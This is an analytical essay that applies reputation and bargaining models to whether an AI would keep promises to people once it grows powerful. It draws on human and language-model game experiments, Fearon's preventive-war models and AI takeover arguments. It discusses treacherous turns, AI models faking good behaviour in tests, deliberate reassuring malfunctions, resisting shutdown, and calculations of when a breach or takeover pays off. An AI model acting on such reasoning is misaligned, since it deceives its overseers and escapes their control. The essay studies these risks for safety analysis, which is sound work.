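In the promise game as described so far, a trustee that breaks its word gets nothing afterwards. The debt model suggests a more general version, in which it gets w in every later round by itself. If another round follows with probability c, keeping promises is at least as good as breaking one when

5 / (1 − c) ≥ 10 + cw / (1 − c), that is, when c ≥ 5 / (10 − w).

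When w is 0, the critical value of c is 1/2. It rises to about 0.71 when w is 3 and to 0.83 when w is 4. When w reaches 5, the trustee does as well alone as by keeping its promises, and no value of c below 1 is high enough. For an AI, w would include the benefit of anything it could keep after a breach, such as money or computing power that people gave it while they trusted it.

How well the trustee could do alone matters more than when the relationship ends. If it could do at least as well alone, a strategic trustee has no reason to keep its word, even when the end is distant or uncertain. If it would do worse alone, much depends on who can foresee the end. Trust fails from the first round if the date is common knowledge, but it can last until dealings stop if the trustee doesn't know the date. When the trustee itself causes the end, the truster cannot treat it as a random event with an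 average loss, because the trustee has most reason to leave when a great deal is at stake and little of value remains to come.

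## How people and language models behave as an end approaches

Selten predicted that people would not follow backward induction in a long game. Economists have since tested this by paying students to play games with a known last round. The students mostly cooperate early and cheat near the end, much as the reputation models predict. But they have to learn this pattern, and they begin to cheat earlier as they gain experience.

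### Learning to cheat at the end

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 25 times. In each round, both players got 60 pfennigs if they both cooperated and 10 if they both cheated. If only one cheated, that player got 145 and the other lost 50. Each student kept meeting the same five people, but the experimenters told the students that they would have a new anonymous partner in every game. As far as they knew, a reputation could last ten rounds at most.

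In the first game, only three of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least four rounds in a row and then stopped for good once someone cheated. By game 13, 16 pairs did so, and in the last five games nearly all of them did. Between games 13 and 25, the average round in which students intended to start cheating fell from 9.2 to 7.4. The groups diverged, although they all played by the same rules. By the last game, the average was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another.

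Selten and Stoecker explain the shift as learning from experience. A student whose partner cheats first often plans to cheat one round earlier in the next game. A student who cheats first may plan to wait one round longer, since the partner might have gone on cooperating. Only 21 of 585 reactions went in a direction the theory rules out. The students were in effect working through the first steps of backward induction by trial and error. Whether cooperation would eventually have disappeared is unclear, because the experiment ended while the average was still falling.

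Selten and Stoecker object that the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues predicts the mature pattern even for beginners. This is a good objection to the model as an account of how people reason, though it matters less if the model is meant only for experienced players. The experiment also provides some support for the model's main assumption, because three of the 35 students were close to being committed types. They cooperated through round ten unless their partner cheated first, and they explained in writing that this was their policy, though nobody had paid them to adopt it.

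### How much trust a game requires

Later experiments seemed to disagree about the effect of experience. Andreoni and Miller (1993), for example, found that players first cheated later in the game as they gained experience. To settle the question, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They also ran a new experiment in which New York University students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds.

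In experiments, beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and cheating. With practice, most players settle on a simple plan of cooperating up to a chosen round, as long as the partner does, and then cheating for good. In experiments with at least eight rounds, fewer than half of the players' choices fitted such a plan in the first game. By the last game, more than three quarters did in all but one version. As beginners stop cheating haphazardly in the early rounds, the average round of first cheating moves later. This can hide the fact that pairs who cooperate from the start begin cheating earlier as they gain experience. In the eight-round game most favourable to cooperation, the most common round for cooperation to break down, leaving aside round one, became earlier by about one round for every ten games played. The shift was slightly faster among the students in Bielefeld.

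Embrey and colleagues also measured how much trust a game requires. Take the Bielefeld payoffs and two possible strategies: cheating throughout, or cooperating until the partner cheats and then cheating forever. Two cooperators get 600 each over ten rounds. Someone who always cheats gets 145 + 9 × 10 = 235 from a cooperator, so finding a like-minded partner is worth 365 more to a cooperator than cheating. If the partner always cheats, a cooperator gets 40 instead of 100, a loss of 60. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance of a like-minded partner is above

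60 / (365 + 60) ≈ 0.14.

This is the trust threshold for the game as a whole. To compare games, one can scale the payoffs so that a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 and a round of mutual cheating 0. If a lone cheat gets g more than a cooperator and its partner loses ℓ, the threshold for a game of H rounds is ℓ / (H − 1 − g + ℓ). The new experiment combined two lengths with two sets of payoffs (g = 1 and ℓ = 1.42 for mild temptation, g = 2.5 and ℓ = 2.83 for strong):

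| Game | Threshold | Cooperation in round one |
|---|---|---|
| **4 rounds, strong temptation** | 0.85 | quickly fell to about 20% |
| **4 rounds, mild temptation** | about 0.4 | mostly 40–60% |
| **8 rounds, strong temptation** | about 0.4 | mostly 40–60% |
| **8 rounds, mild temptation** | 0.19 | rose to nearly 90% |

The two games in the middle require very different numbers of steps of backward induction but about the same trust, and players started them in much the same way. This is evidence against the common idea that people cooperate more in long games because they can't reason back from a distant end. Longer games seem mainly to make trust more valuable.

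In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they thought their partner would do and found the answers generally accurate. Players also expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a fixed end than in games with a random one. Embrey and colleagues calculated that, in the eight-round game with mild temptation, the best reply to the other players was to start cheating in round 7 or 8 in the first game, but in round 5 or 6 by the last game.

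To see where this would lead, they estimated a learning rule for each player and simulated many more games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the eight-round game with mild temptation, more than 80% of players could still be cooperating in round one after long experience, although the rate was slowly falling. The simulations extrapolate from 30 games to 1,000, so they are weak evidence about the long run, but they do show that cooperation can unravel too slowly to matter to people who play only a few dozen times.

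### Lenders, borrowers and chain stores

Games with hidden types test the reputation models more directly. In Camerer and Weigelt's eight-round lending game, people played roughly as the model predicts. Their departures from it made sense if they believed there was about a 17% chance that others would cooperate even when cooperating earned those others less. Camerer and Weigelt called this belief a "homemade" prior because players brought it with them to the experiment.

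Such a prior can shorten the endgame considerably. Suppose that one borrower in ten truly prefers to repay and that the lenders' trust threshold is 0.8. The model then predicts an endgame of 11 rounds, so nobody lends in an eight-round game. If lenders believe that 17% of the other borrowers will repay anyway, their prior rises from 0.10 to about 0.25, the endgame shrinks to seven rounds, and lending begins.

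A prior of 17% would also fit the prisoner's dilemma experiments, where experienced players typically stopped cooperating with about three or four rounds left. That prior gives an endgame of three rounds in the promise game with a threshold of one half, but the games differ, so the match may be a coincidence. With the payoffs used earlier and a 17% chance of a tit-for-tat partner, the proof by Kreps and colleagues guarantees cooperation by a strategic player only when more than 49 rounds remain. People cooperated with far fewer rounds left, which the proof allows but doesn't predict.

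The models also have trouble explaining why the endgame grows with experience, since it should grow only if the prior, players' initial faith in others, falls. With a threshold of one half, each halving of the prior adds about one round. Students in Bielefeld would then have to lose more than two thirds of that faith to produce the shift seen there. That is possible, because they kept meeting partners who cheated near the end. However, when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, unraveling sped up only a little, so cooperation does not seem to have depended on a few unusually cooperative people.

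The homemade prior did poorly in a later test. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* (1992), Ochs and Neral got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt with the same payoffs, but they also changed what borrowers could earn. In the model, a larger gain from defaulting makes lenders lend more often in the endgame. Behaviour in the experiment changed, but not in the direction the model predicts. No homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain this, and the prior Ochs and Neral estimated from their own data was inconsistent with the earlier estimate. People probably do expect some strangers to be trustworthy, but a prior that changes from one experiment to the next is of little use for predicting how long an endgame will last.

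The chain-store game gave a similarly mixed result. In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994), one monopolist faced a series of eight entrants. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, whether or not the experiment included strong monopolists. Without strong monopolists, the game is close to Selten's own, so his guess about how people would play it was right. A slight suspicion among the entrants that the monopolist was strong could make fighting worthwhile. If an entrant enters only when a fight is less likely than not, a prior above 1 in 256 that the monopolist is strong deters the first of eight.

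Yet the data contradicted several predictions of the Kreps–Wilson model and some predictions of more general models of the same kind. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) add that the players had so few options that the results are of little use for understanding real price wars. Having few options is less of a drawback for studying promises, where the choice is often just to keep one's word or break it.

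### Guessing when the end will come

When the end is random and the chance of another round is constant, no round is a better time to cheat than any other, but some people look for one anyway. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had 100 students play 24 prisoner's dilemma games against a computer. The students knew that the computer would cooperate until they cheated and then cheat for the rest of the game. They also knew the chance of another round, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. With these payoffs, the best strategy was to cooperate in every round when that chance was above 0.5 and to cheat in every round when it was below.

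The students' first-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at the lowest chance of another round to 76% at the highest. But many who started by cooperating cheated later in the same game, although nothing had changed. Duffy and colleagues suggest that they were "sniping", or cheating in the round they guessed would be the last. They could not have been afraid of being cheated first, since they knew the computer's strategy.

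Students who did better on a test of careful reasoning were less likely to make the pointless mistake of cooperating again after cheating, but more likely to snipe. A random end may therefore protect a truster less than the theory implies, because a partner can act on a hunch about the end date, even a groundless one. A partner with real information about the date would have a better reason to do the same.

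### Language models with a known last round

Researchers have given language models the same games by describing the rules in text and asking for a move. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The instructions said there would be ten rounds. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both cheated. If only one cheated, it got 10 and the other got nothing.

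If its partner cheated in round one and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cheated in all nine remaining rounds. But against a partner that always cooperated, it scored 80 points, or 8 in every round, so it passed up the extra 2 points for cheating in the announced final round. Llama 2 never cheated, and Claude 2 cheated in 80–90% of rounds whoever its partner was. A very high or low overall rate of cheating may therefore have nothing to do with the approaching end.

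Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, isolated the effect of telling models which round will be the last. They paired Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 with one another and with copies of themselves. When told that a game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no earlier round, while the other four models still cooperated to the end.

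GPT-5 took the first step of backward induction but not the second, which was to cheat in round nine because it expected a copy of itself to cheat in round ten. People with some practice go further. In most of the experiments that Embrey and colleagues reviewed, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to that level. But the comparison favours the human players, because they could learn from many earlier games while the models started each game afresh.

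The four models that kept cooperating may have missed the opportunity to cheat, or they may have been inclined to cooperate. In a different part of the study, with no announced end, Pal and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions. When told to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini cheated almost all the time. When told to be saints, four of the five models cooperated whatever their partner did. These models were evidently able to cheat, and their cooperation depended on their instructions. Because one sentence could reverse it, their disposition to cooperate was much weaker than a committed type's.

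### Language models with a random end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which language models played against simple programs such as tit-for-tat and against one another. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and wrote a short explanation for each. Their instructions stated the chance that the game would end after each round and told them to maximise their total score. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next of the five phases. The newer models from Google and OpenAI cooperated at these rates:

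| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 88% |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% |

With the payoffs in these tournaments, patient players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Gemini's behaviour fits this well. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when another round was least likely, and it died out after two phases of the tournament in which each round had a 75% chance of being the last.

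The contrast is large, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each set of conditions only once, and the 96% figure comes from only those two phases. Gemini's figure is harder to explain as a reaction to hostile partners, because games in that tournament lasted 1.3 rounds on average and most of its moves were opening moves. The older models differed in the same way, but less. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

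Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' written explanations show them reasoning about how long the game would last. The explanations do mention the game's length, but they are sometimes wrong about what it implies. Gemini once cited a 25% chance of the game ending as a reason to go for short-term points, although cooperation can easily be worthwhile at that probability. An explanation written before a move may have influenced it, but the tournaments did not test this, for example by having the models play without writing explanations.

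Pal and colleagues also varied the chance of the game ending, from 1% to 50%. As the end became more likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro again cooperated less, and GPT-5 became less willing to return to cooperation after it alone or both players had cheated. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not react. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Points, announcements and equal players

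A student in Bielefeld who cheated a cooperating partner in the last round earned an extra 85 pfennigs, but a language model that does the same gets only points it cannot spend. Its moves show how it plays a game described to it, and may be a poor guide to how it would act if it had a real stake in the outcome.

The last round of such a game is also not the model's last dealing with people, because researchers and developers read the results and may use them to decide how much to trust the model. A strategic AI that understood this would have a reason to cooperate even in round ten, so its good behaviour there would be pooling. The experiments with students mostly avoided this problem by keeping the players anonymous.

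In all of these experiments, the rules end the game, and the players know either when it will end or the odds that it will. Neither player can cause the end or prepare for it in secret. The two sides also stay equal. Their moves and payoffs are the same in round ten as in round one, and a player who cheats early still faces a partner that can retaliate. If an AI's growing power ended the game instead, the AI could have more to gain from a breach as time went on and less to fear afterwards.

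## When one side's power makes future dealings irrelevant

Game theorists can avoid the problem of a known last round by having the game end at a random time. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is usually more realistic, since people can rarely be certain that they will never deal with each other again. But they add that the game is sometimes plainly over, because one party has become strong enough to betray the other with no realistic chance of retaliation. The two may live side by side for centuries afterwards, but the stronger no longer has a reason to care what the weaker thinks of it.

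### Four conditions

Power ends the game in this way when four conditions hold:

- The weaker side can no longer punish a breach.
- The weaker side has nothing left that the stronger side cannot obtain alone.
- No third party who matters to the stronger side will react.
- The stronger side is confident of all this.

A party in this position has passed the power threshold, the point at which it can break its promises without a loss that matters to it. Suppose the promise game always has a 90% chance of another round. A trustee that always keeps its promises gets 5 per round, for an expected total of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. If it could get 5 in every later round by itself, breaking a promise would bring it 10 now and an expected 45 later, for a total of 55, so a strategic trustee would break it.

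A penalty of more than 5 would reverse this decision, but the truster must survive the breach to impose it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Repeated dealing cannot protect them, however much they value the future, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate. An AI's breach would be similar if it disabled the people who might otherwise shut the AI down.

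As in the debt model, a trustee that would do worse alone might keep its word even without fear of punishment. Redwood Research proposes something like this for misaligned AIs. People would hold most of an AI's payment in escrow until they could judge whether it had kept its side of the deal, giving the AI a stake in a future that people control. That stake would no longer give the AI a reason to keep the deal once it could take as much for itself.

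Outsiders could also make a breach unprofitable by refusing to deal with the trustee afterwards. With these numbers, dealing with them would have to be worth more than about 0.56 a round to the trustee. For a superintelligence, the outsiders who mattered might be other AIs.

Finally, the trustee may doubt that it is strong enough to succeed. If people would shut it down after a failed breach, leaving it with nothing, breaking the promise is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50/55, or about 91%. But the required chance falls quickly as the prize grows. If a successful breach brought the trustee 50 in every later round, it would be worth 460 in total, and a chance of about 11% would be enough. Redwood Research counts a misaligned AI as "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Even a 1% chance would be worth taking for an AI that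 valued resources in proportion to their amount, if success brought it more than about 110 times as much in every later round as keeping its word did. An AI might therefore break its promises well before it could do so safely.

The four conditions remove a strategic party's reasons for keeping a promise, but the party will break it only if it gains something by doing so. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, cites a study which found that losers of wars often kept some bargaining power even after the winners had destroyed their forces. If the losers' demands were small enough, the winners were better off giving in than using force again. People might survive beside a much stronger AI on similar terms, but they would keep only what was not worth the AI's trouble to take. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not give up even a small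 quantity of resources to keep an old promise.

### Broken treaties and kept ones

The main historical example in *If Anyone Builds It* is European colonists' treatment of Native Americans. Some tribes made treaties with the Europeans, who later decided they wanted the treaty lands and drove the tribes off once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Europeans as being, from their own perspective, on the last round of the game.

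The example fits the four conditions fairly well. The tribes could not punish the breach, and the Europeans could take the land without their cooperation. Other countries might have reacted, but Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the colonial powers had no spotless reputation to lose, since nobody considered them perfectly trustworthy. The decision-makers may also have stopped feeling moral qualms about how they treated foreigners who no longer threatened them. A second example comes from eighteenth-century India, where the East India Company offered to make the military commander Mir Jafar the ruler of Bengal but was soon effectively ruling it itself.

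Yudkowsky and Soares admit that in some cases a European faction mostly kept its agreement, and that some of the tribes concerned still exist. Many rulers also rewarded the people who had helped them to power, including foreigners. Without a count of broken and kept agreements, we cannot tell from these examples how often a supreme party betrays a weaker one. The Europeans who kept treaties may still have needed those tribes as allies or trading partners, in which case the game was not over. If they could have broken the treaties without losing anything and kept them anyway, they were acting as a committed type would.

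The kept treaties therefore don't refute the claim that supremacy removes the incentive to keep a promise, but they suggest that some people keep promises without that incentive. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this about people but deny that it will be true of AIs.

### Could an AI be a committed type?

They think weaker AIs may well keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this disposition to fail as the AI becomes superintelligent. They suggest treating the grown AI as a different person from the young one, just as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. A young AI could therefore make a promise sincerely and be wrong about what it would later do. Even if training did produce a lasting preference for keeping deals, they expect it to be distorted, so that a superintelligence could satisfy it in some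 strange way that didn't help people.

*If Anyone Builds It* also considers a case in which both sides badly want an honest deal. A laboratory has a young AI, and a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and that AI. The young AI has a strong incentive to bind itself to a fair bargain. But even if it can, people cannot tell a lasting commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. The AI could offer them tools for examining its mind, but they would have to trust its claim that the tools worked. It could help design safeguards, but an AI clever enough to build robust ones could also leave itself a way around them.

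Two superintelligences might solve this problem by inspecting each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied simple programs that can read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different languages. Their cooperation doesn't depend on reputation or a next round, because each can check the other's type directly. People cannot do this with an AI, and they would also face the harder task of predicting the decisions of the superintelligence it was going to become.

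*Honorable AI* proposes a more hopeful plan, which is to make or find an AI of roughly human ability that would keep its promises even in extreme situations. People would offer it half the universe in return for a promise to prevent anyone from building other human-level AIs for 1,000 years and otherwise to disturb human life as little as possible. If it agreed, they would let it grow. The essay argues that honour is far more common among possible minds than human values or a willingness to accept correction. Its main reason is that some people would probably keep such a promise to aliens, and that a careful judge could pick one of them out.

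Much of the disagreement is about whether the prior probability of a committed type is close to zero. The prior determines how good a test for honour has to be. Suppose a test passes 90% of honourable AIs, and people want to be 99% sure that any AI that passes is honourable. If one AI in ten is honourable, the test can pass at most about one dishonourable AI in 1,000. If only one in 1,000 is honourable, it can pass at most about one dishonourable AI in 110,000. If only one in a billion is honourable, no realistic test would be good enough.

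*Honorable AI* acknowledges this difficulty and suggests judging candidate AIs by their past conduct and by what they have written about keeping promises in strange circumstances. Ideally, the candidates would live in simulated worlds and not know that anyone outside was looking for an honourable mind, because an AI that knew this would have a reason to fake honour. The essay also predicts that AIs trained directly to pass tests of integrity would overwhelmingly fail to act honourably when it mattered.

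The two works largely agree on that last point. *Honorable AI* guesses that learning how to make an honourable mind might take a century of work, and says that a company racing its rivals would not get near that. So neither work gives much reason to trust an AI built under present conditions. They disagree more about what careful people could achieve with plenty of time, and about whether honour would survive the AI's growth. *Honorable AI* thinks that a careful mind could preserve its promise as it improved itself, but that a randomly chosen person in the same position would probably fail. The promise might have to last for more than a million years of the AI's subjective time, and nobody has observed any mind change that much.

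The prior needed to justify a deal depends on what happens if people refuse it. *Honorable AI* assumes that humanity is probably about to lose control of the world anyway. If refusing led to a good future only one time in ten, and a kept promise guaranteed one, relying on the AI would be worthwhile at any probability above 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that someone who needs a working car gains nothing by convincing himself that he has no other option. Both points are correct, because having worse alternatives lowers the probability needed to justify the deal without making the AI any more likely to keep its word.

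### The treacherous turn

Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and then, because it has become strong enough, begins to pursue its own goals without warning or provocation.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes two levels of capability that could make future dealings irrelevant to an AI. At one level, the AI can take what it wants by force, so it no longer needs to trade. At the other, it can resist people who try to shut it down or change its goals, so it no longer needs to seem friendly. An AI might reach these levels at different times. If it could resist a shutdown but still relied on people to run its power stations, it would have a reason to keep dealing with them.

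Bostrom's story also explains why a good record might mislead people. As self-driving vehicles and military robots improve, they cause fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A team then tests a more general AI in a closed environment, sees it behave well and lets it out. In terms of the reputation models, the AI's good behaviour in the test is pooling. In Kreps and Wilson's models, the other side has some warning, because a strategic player begins to waver at a foreseeable stage. Bostrom's AI can choose when to stop behaving well, and people may not know how strong it has become.

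Some of Bostrom's cases don't fit a reputation model. In one, an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it can do so only by giving useful answers and earning money. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it has no hidden plan, so even a perfect reading of its intentions would find nothing wrong. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a young AI's sincerity is not enough.

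In another case, the AI doesn't mind being shut down, because it expects its programmers to build another AI with similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate trust the next system more. The threat of shutdown doesn't deter such an AI, even while it is weak. Bostrom offers these cases as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

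### Why a foreseen shift spoils deals now

People who expect an AI to pass the power threshold may refuse to deal with it, or shut it down, while they still can. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. A state that is losing power may start a preventive war because it does not trust its rival to honour an agreement after the balance has shifted.

In a simple example based on Fearon's model, two states can peacefully divide or fight over a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, each loses 0.1 and the winner takes the whole prize in both periods. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war falls from 0.7 in the first period to 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first period is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to that state.

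If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the first period's entire prize, 1. In the second period, war would bring it only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rising state needs to offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, and it attacks.

The war leaves both sides worse off than they could have been. The rising state expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from it. If it instead gave up all of the first prize and 0.4 of the second, it would get 0.6 and the declining state would get 1.4. The rising state would promise this, but in the second period it could offer 0.2 instead, and the declining state would have to accept. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

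The deal could still work if there is a chance that the rising state is a committed type. Suppose the declining state expects to get the promised 0.4 with probability p and 0.2 otherwise. Peace is then worth 1.2 + 0.2p to it, which is at least 1.3 when p is one half or more. If p is lower, the deal fails, even though both sides would benefit from peace.

The states in Fearon's model know each other's motives and agree about who is stronger. The declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once the other state has grown stronger, not because it expects a later attack. Better information about an AI's motives would solve this kind of problem only if it showed that the AI would keep its word.

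The example assumes that the rising state dictates the terms in the second period. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers the most that a rising state could credibly concede. In the example, the rising state could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a later war, so it would never accept less than 0.6 but might have to accept exactly that. The declining state would then get 0.4 in the second period and up to 1.4 in total, so it would have no reason to fight. The table shows how the answer changes with the size of the shift.

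| Declining state's later chance of winning | War now | Peace, if the rising state sets the later terms | Peace, if the declining state sets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 1.3 | up to 1.4 | up to 1.6 |
| **0.3** | 1.3 | up to 1.2 | up to 1.4 |
| **0.1** | 1.3 | up to 1.0 | up to 1.2 |

If the chance falls only to 0.5, peace is possible whoever sets the terms. If it falls to 0.1, nothing the rising state could credibly promise is enough. Under Powell's general condition, the states cannot avoid a costly conflict if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

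Powell found the same mechanism behind wars that begin because striking first is an advantage. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. Suppose a war destroys a tenth of the prize and both sides are very patient. Then no peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points.

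The historical evidence for preventive war is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so Fearon thinks the fear of decline contributed to the war but was not enough to cause it.

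With a rising AI, people are in the position of the declining state, and "war" can mean just switching the AI off or never letting it grow. That would be much less destructive than a war between states, and a superintelligence would probably dictate the later terms. People who thought the AI was a strategic type would therefore have good reason to refuse a deal early, even if the AI sincerely wanted one. An AI that expects more capable successors to replace it is also in a declining position. Redwood Research argues that such an AI may have few good alternatives to a deal with people, though Fearon's model suggests that it might also be tempted to act while it still can.

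Fearon mentions that the rising side could address this problem by giving up some of the sources of its future strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. An AI could similarly accept a limit on its computing power. This would work better than a promise to behave well later, but only if people could check the limit and the AI could not remove it once it had become more powerful.

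### Concessions that shift power

In the examples so far, power shifts regardless of what the two sides agree to. Often, though, the agreement itself causes the shift. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more concessions, and their refusal led to the Winter War. People who give an AI more computing power or greater access to their systems face a similar difficulty, because these concessions may strengthen its position in the next negotiation.

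In his 1996 paper, Fearon showed that the weaker side often should not resist the first demand. In his model, two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and a state that holds more territory is more likely to win a war. If small transfers of territory change the chance of winning only slightly, the states never fight, because the stronger bargainer keeps each demand small enough that the other side prefers giving way to fighting.

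The weaker side can lose everything this way. Suppose each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, war deprives the weaker side of half of what the whole territory yields in a round, whether it wins or loses, and the discount factor is 0.9. The stronger bargainer can then take 0.5% of the whole territory each round. A weaker state that starts with half the territory has nothing left after 100 rounds, even though it foresaw the whole sequence and acted rationally throughout.

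The outcome is different if extra territory adds less to a state's strength, which Fearon calls defence dominance. If ten more percentage points of territory raise the chance of winning by only five points, the demands stop when the stronger bargainer holds 60%. If extra territory adds a lot of strength (offence dominance), the side that starts with more usually ends up with nearly everything. He found that these patterns depend very little on who makes the offers.

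Computing power and access to AI research may be closer to offence dominance, since an AI could use them to become more capable and then obtain more of both. Its share of power could grow until all four conditions held, without its ever breaking a promise. To notice the danger, people would have to track how each agreement affected their ability to refuse the next one, as well as whether the AI honoured it.

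Gradual concessions prevent war only if power shifts gradually too. In Fearon's model, a state may fight to keep a mountain pass or a river crossing if losing it would suddenly make the state much weaker. Powell showed that this shift in power has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of what the states are fighting over. If war destroys a tenth of it, war is certain only if the shift raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. For an AI, the equivalent of the mountain pass might be the ability to do all the work of AI research and development. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects of taking control would improve drastically at that point, so people would have more reason to refuse that concession than any of the smaller ones before it.

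## A reputation model in which the end comes with power

In the trust game with constant stakes, the last promise is worth no more than earlier ones, but it is worth far more if the game ends because an AI passes the power threshold. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips and considers promising its programmers that it will look after their welfare. The AI realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared a shutdown, and that the programmers would probably realise this too.

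A reputation model can represent this situation if the last round's payoffs differ from those of earlier rounds. The model below, adapted from Kreps and Wilson's, is an illustration with hypothetical numbers, not a published result.

In an ordinary round, people who rely on the AI gain 1 if it keeps its promise and lose 1 if the AI breaks it. The AI gets 1 for keeping the promise, 2 for breaking it and nothing if people refuse to rely on it. These are the payoffs of the original promise game divided by five. The trust threshold is 0.5, and the AI gains 1 more by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

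The last round is the power threshold, at which a strategic AI takes a prize worth 1,000. People who trust the AI gain 1 if it keeps its word and lose 99 if it doesn't, so they trust it only if they think the probability that it will keep its word is at least 0.99. Their prior that the AI is the committed type is 0.1. Whether such AIs exist is disputed, and with a prior of zero, trust would unravel from the last round back to the first.

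The result depends on who can foresee the power threshold and what people can do about it:

| | Who knows when the threshold will come | Can people keep the AI from reaching it? | What an earlier breach costs the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People can refuse the last step** | both sides | yes | later trust and the prize |
| **The threshold comes regardless** | both sides | no | later trust only |
| **Only the AI sees the threshold** | the AI | only by ending the dealings in time | later trust and the prize |

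### People can refuse the last step

Suppose the AI can pass the threshold only if people rely on it in the last round, for example by giving it control of its own data centres. A strategic AI would break its promise in that round, so people should rely on it only if they are at least 99% sure it is committed.

One round earlier, a strategic AI randomises as in the constant-stake game, so that a kept promise raises people's belief to exactly 0.99. If their belief beforehand is p, Bayes' rule makes the overall chance of a kept promise p / 0.99. This has to be at least 0.5 for people to rely on the AI, so p has to be at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The same argument gives a cutoff of 0.5 × 0.495 for the round before, and so on. Counting back from the last round, the cutoffs are

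0.99, 0.495, 0.2475, 0.124 and 0.062.

In general, the cutoff with n rounds left is the product of the trust thresholds of the remaining rounds. In Kreps and Wilson's game, every round has the same threshold, b, so the cutoff is bⁿ.

A prior of 0.1 lies between the last two cutoffs, so people rely on the AI if at least five rounds remain but would refuse from the start in a four-round game. The table shows the case of an AI that keeps every promise.

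| Rounds left | Belief before the round | Chance that a strategic AI keeps its promise | Overall chance of a kept promise | How often people rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 or more** | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | always |
| **5** | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.81 | always |
| **4** | 0.124 | 0.43 | 0.5 | half the time |
| **3** | 0.2475 | 0.34 | 0.5 | half the time |
| **2** | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.5 | half the time |
| **1** | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | one time in 1,000 |

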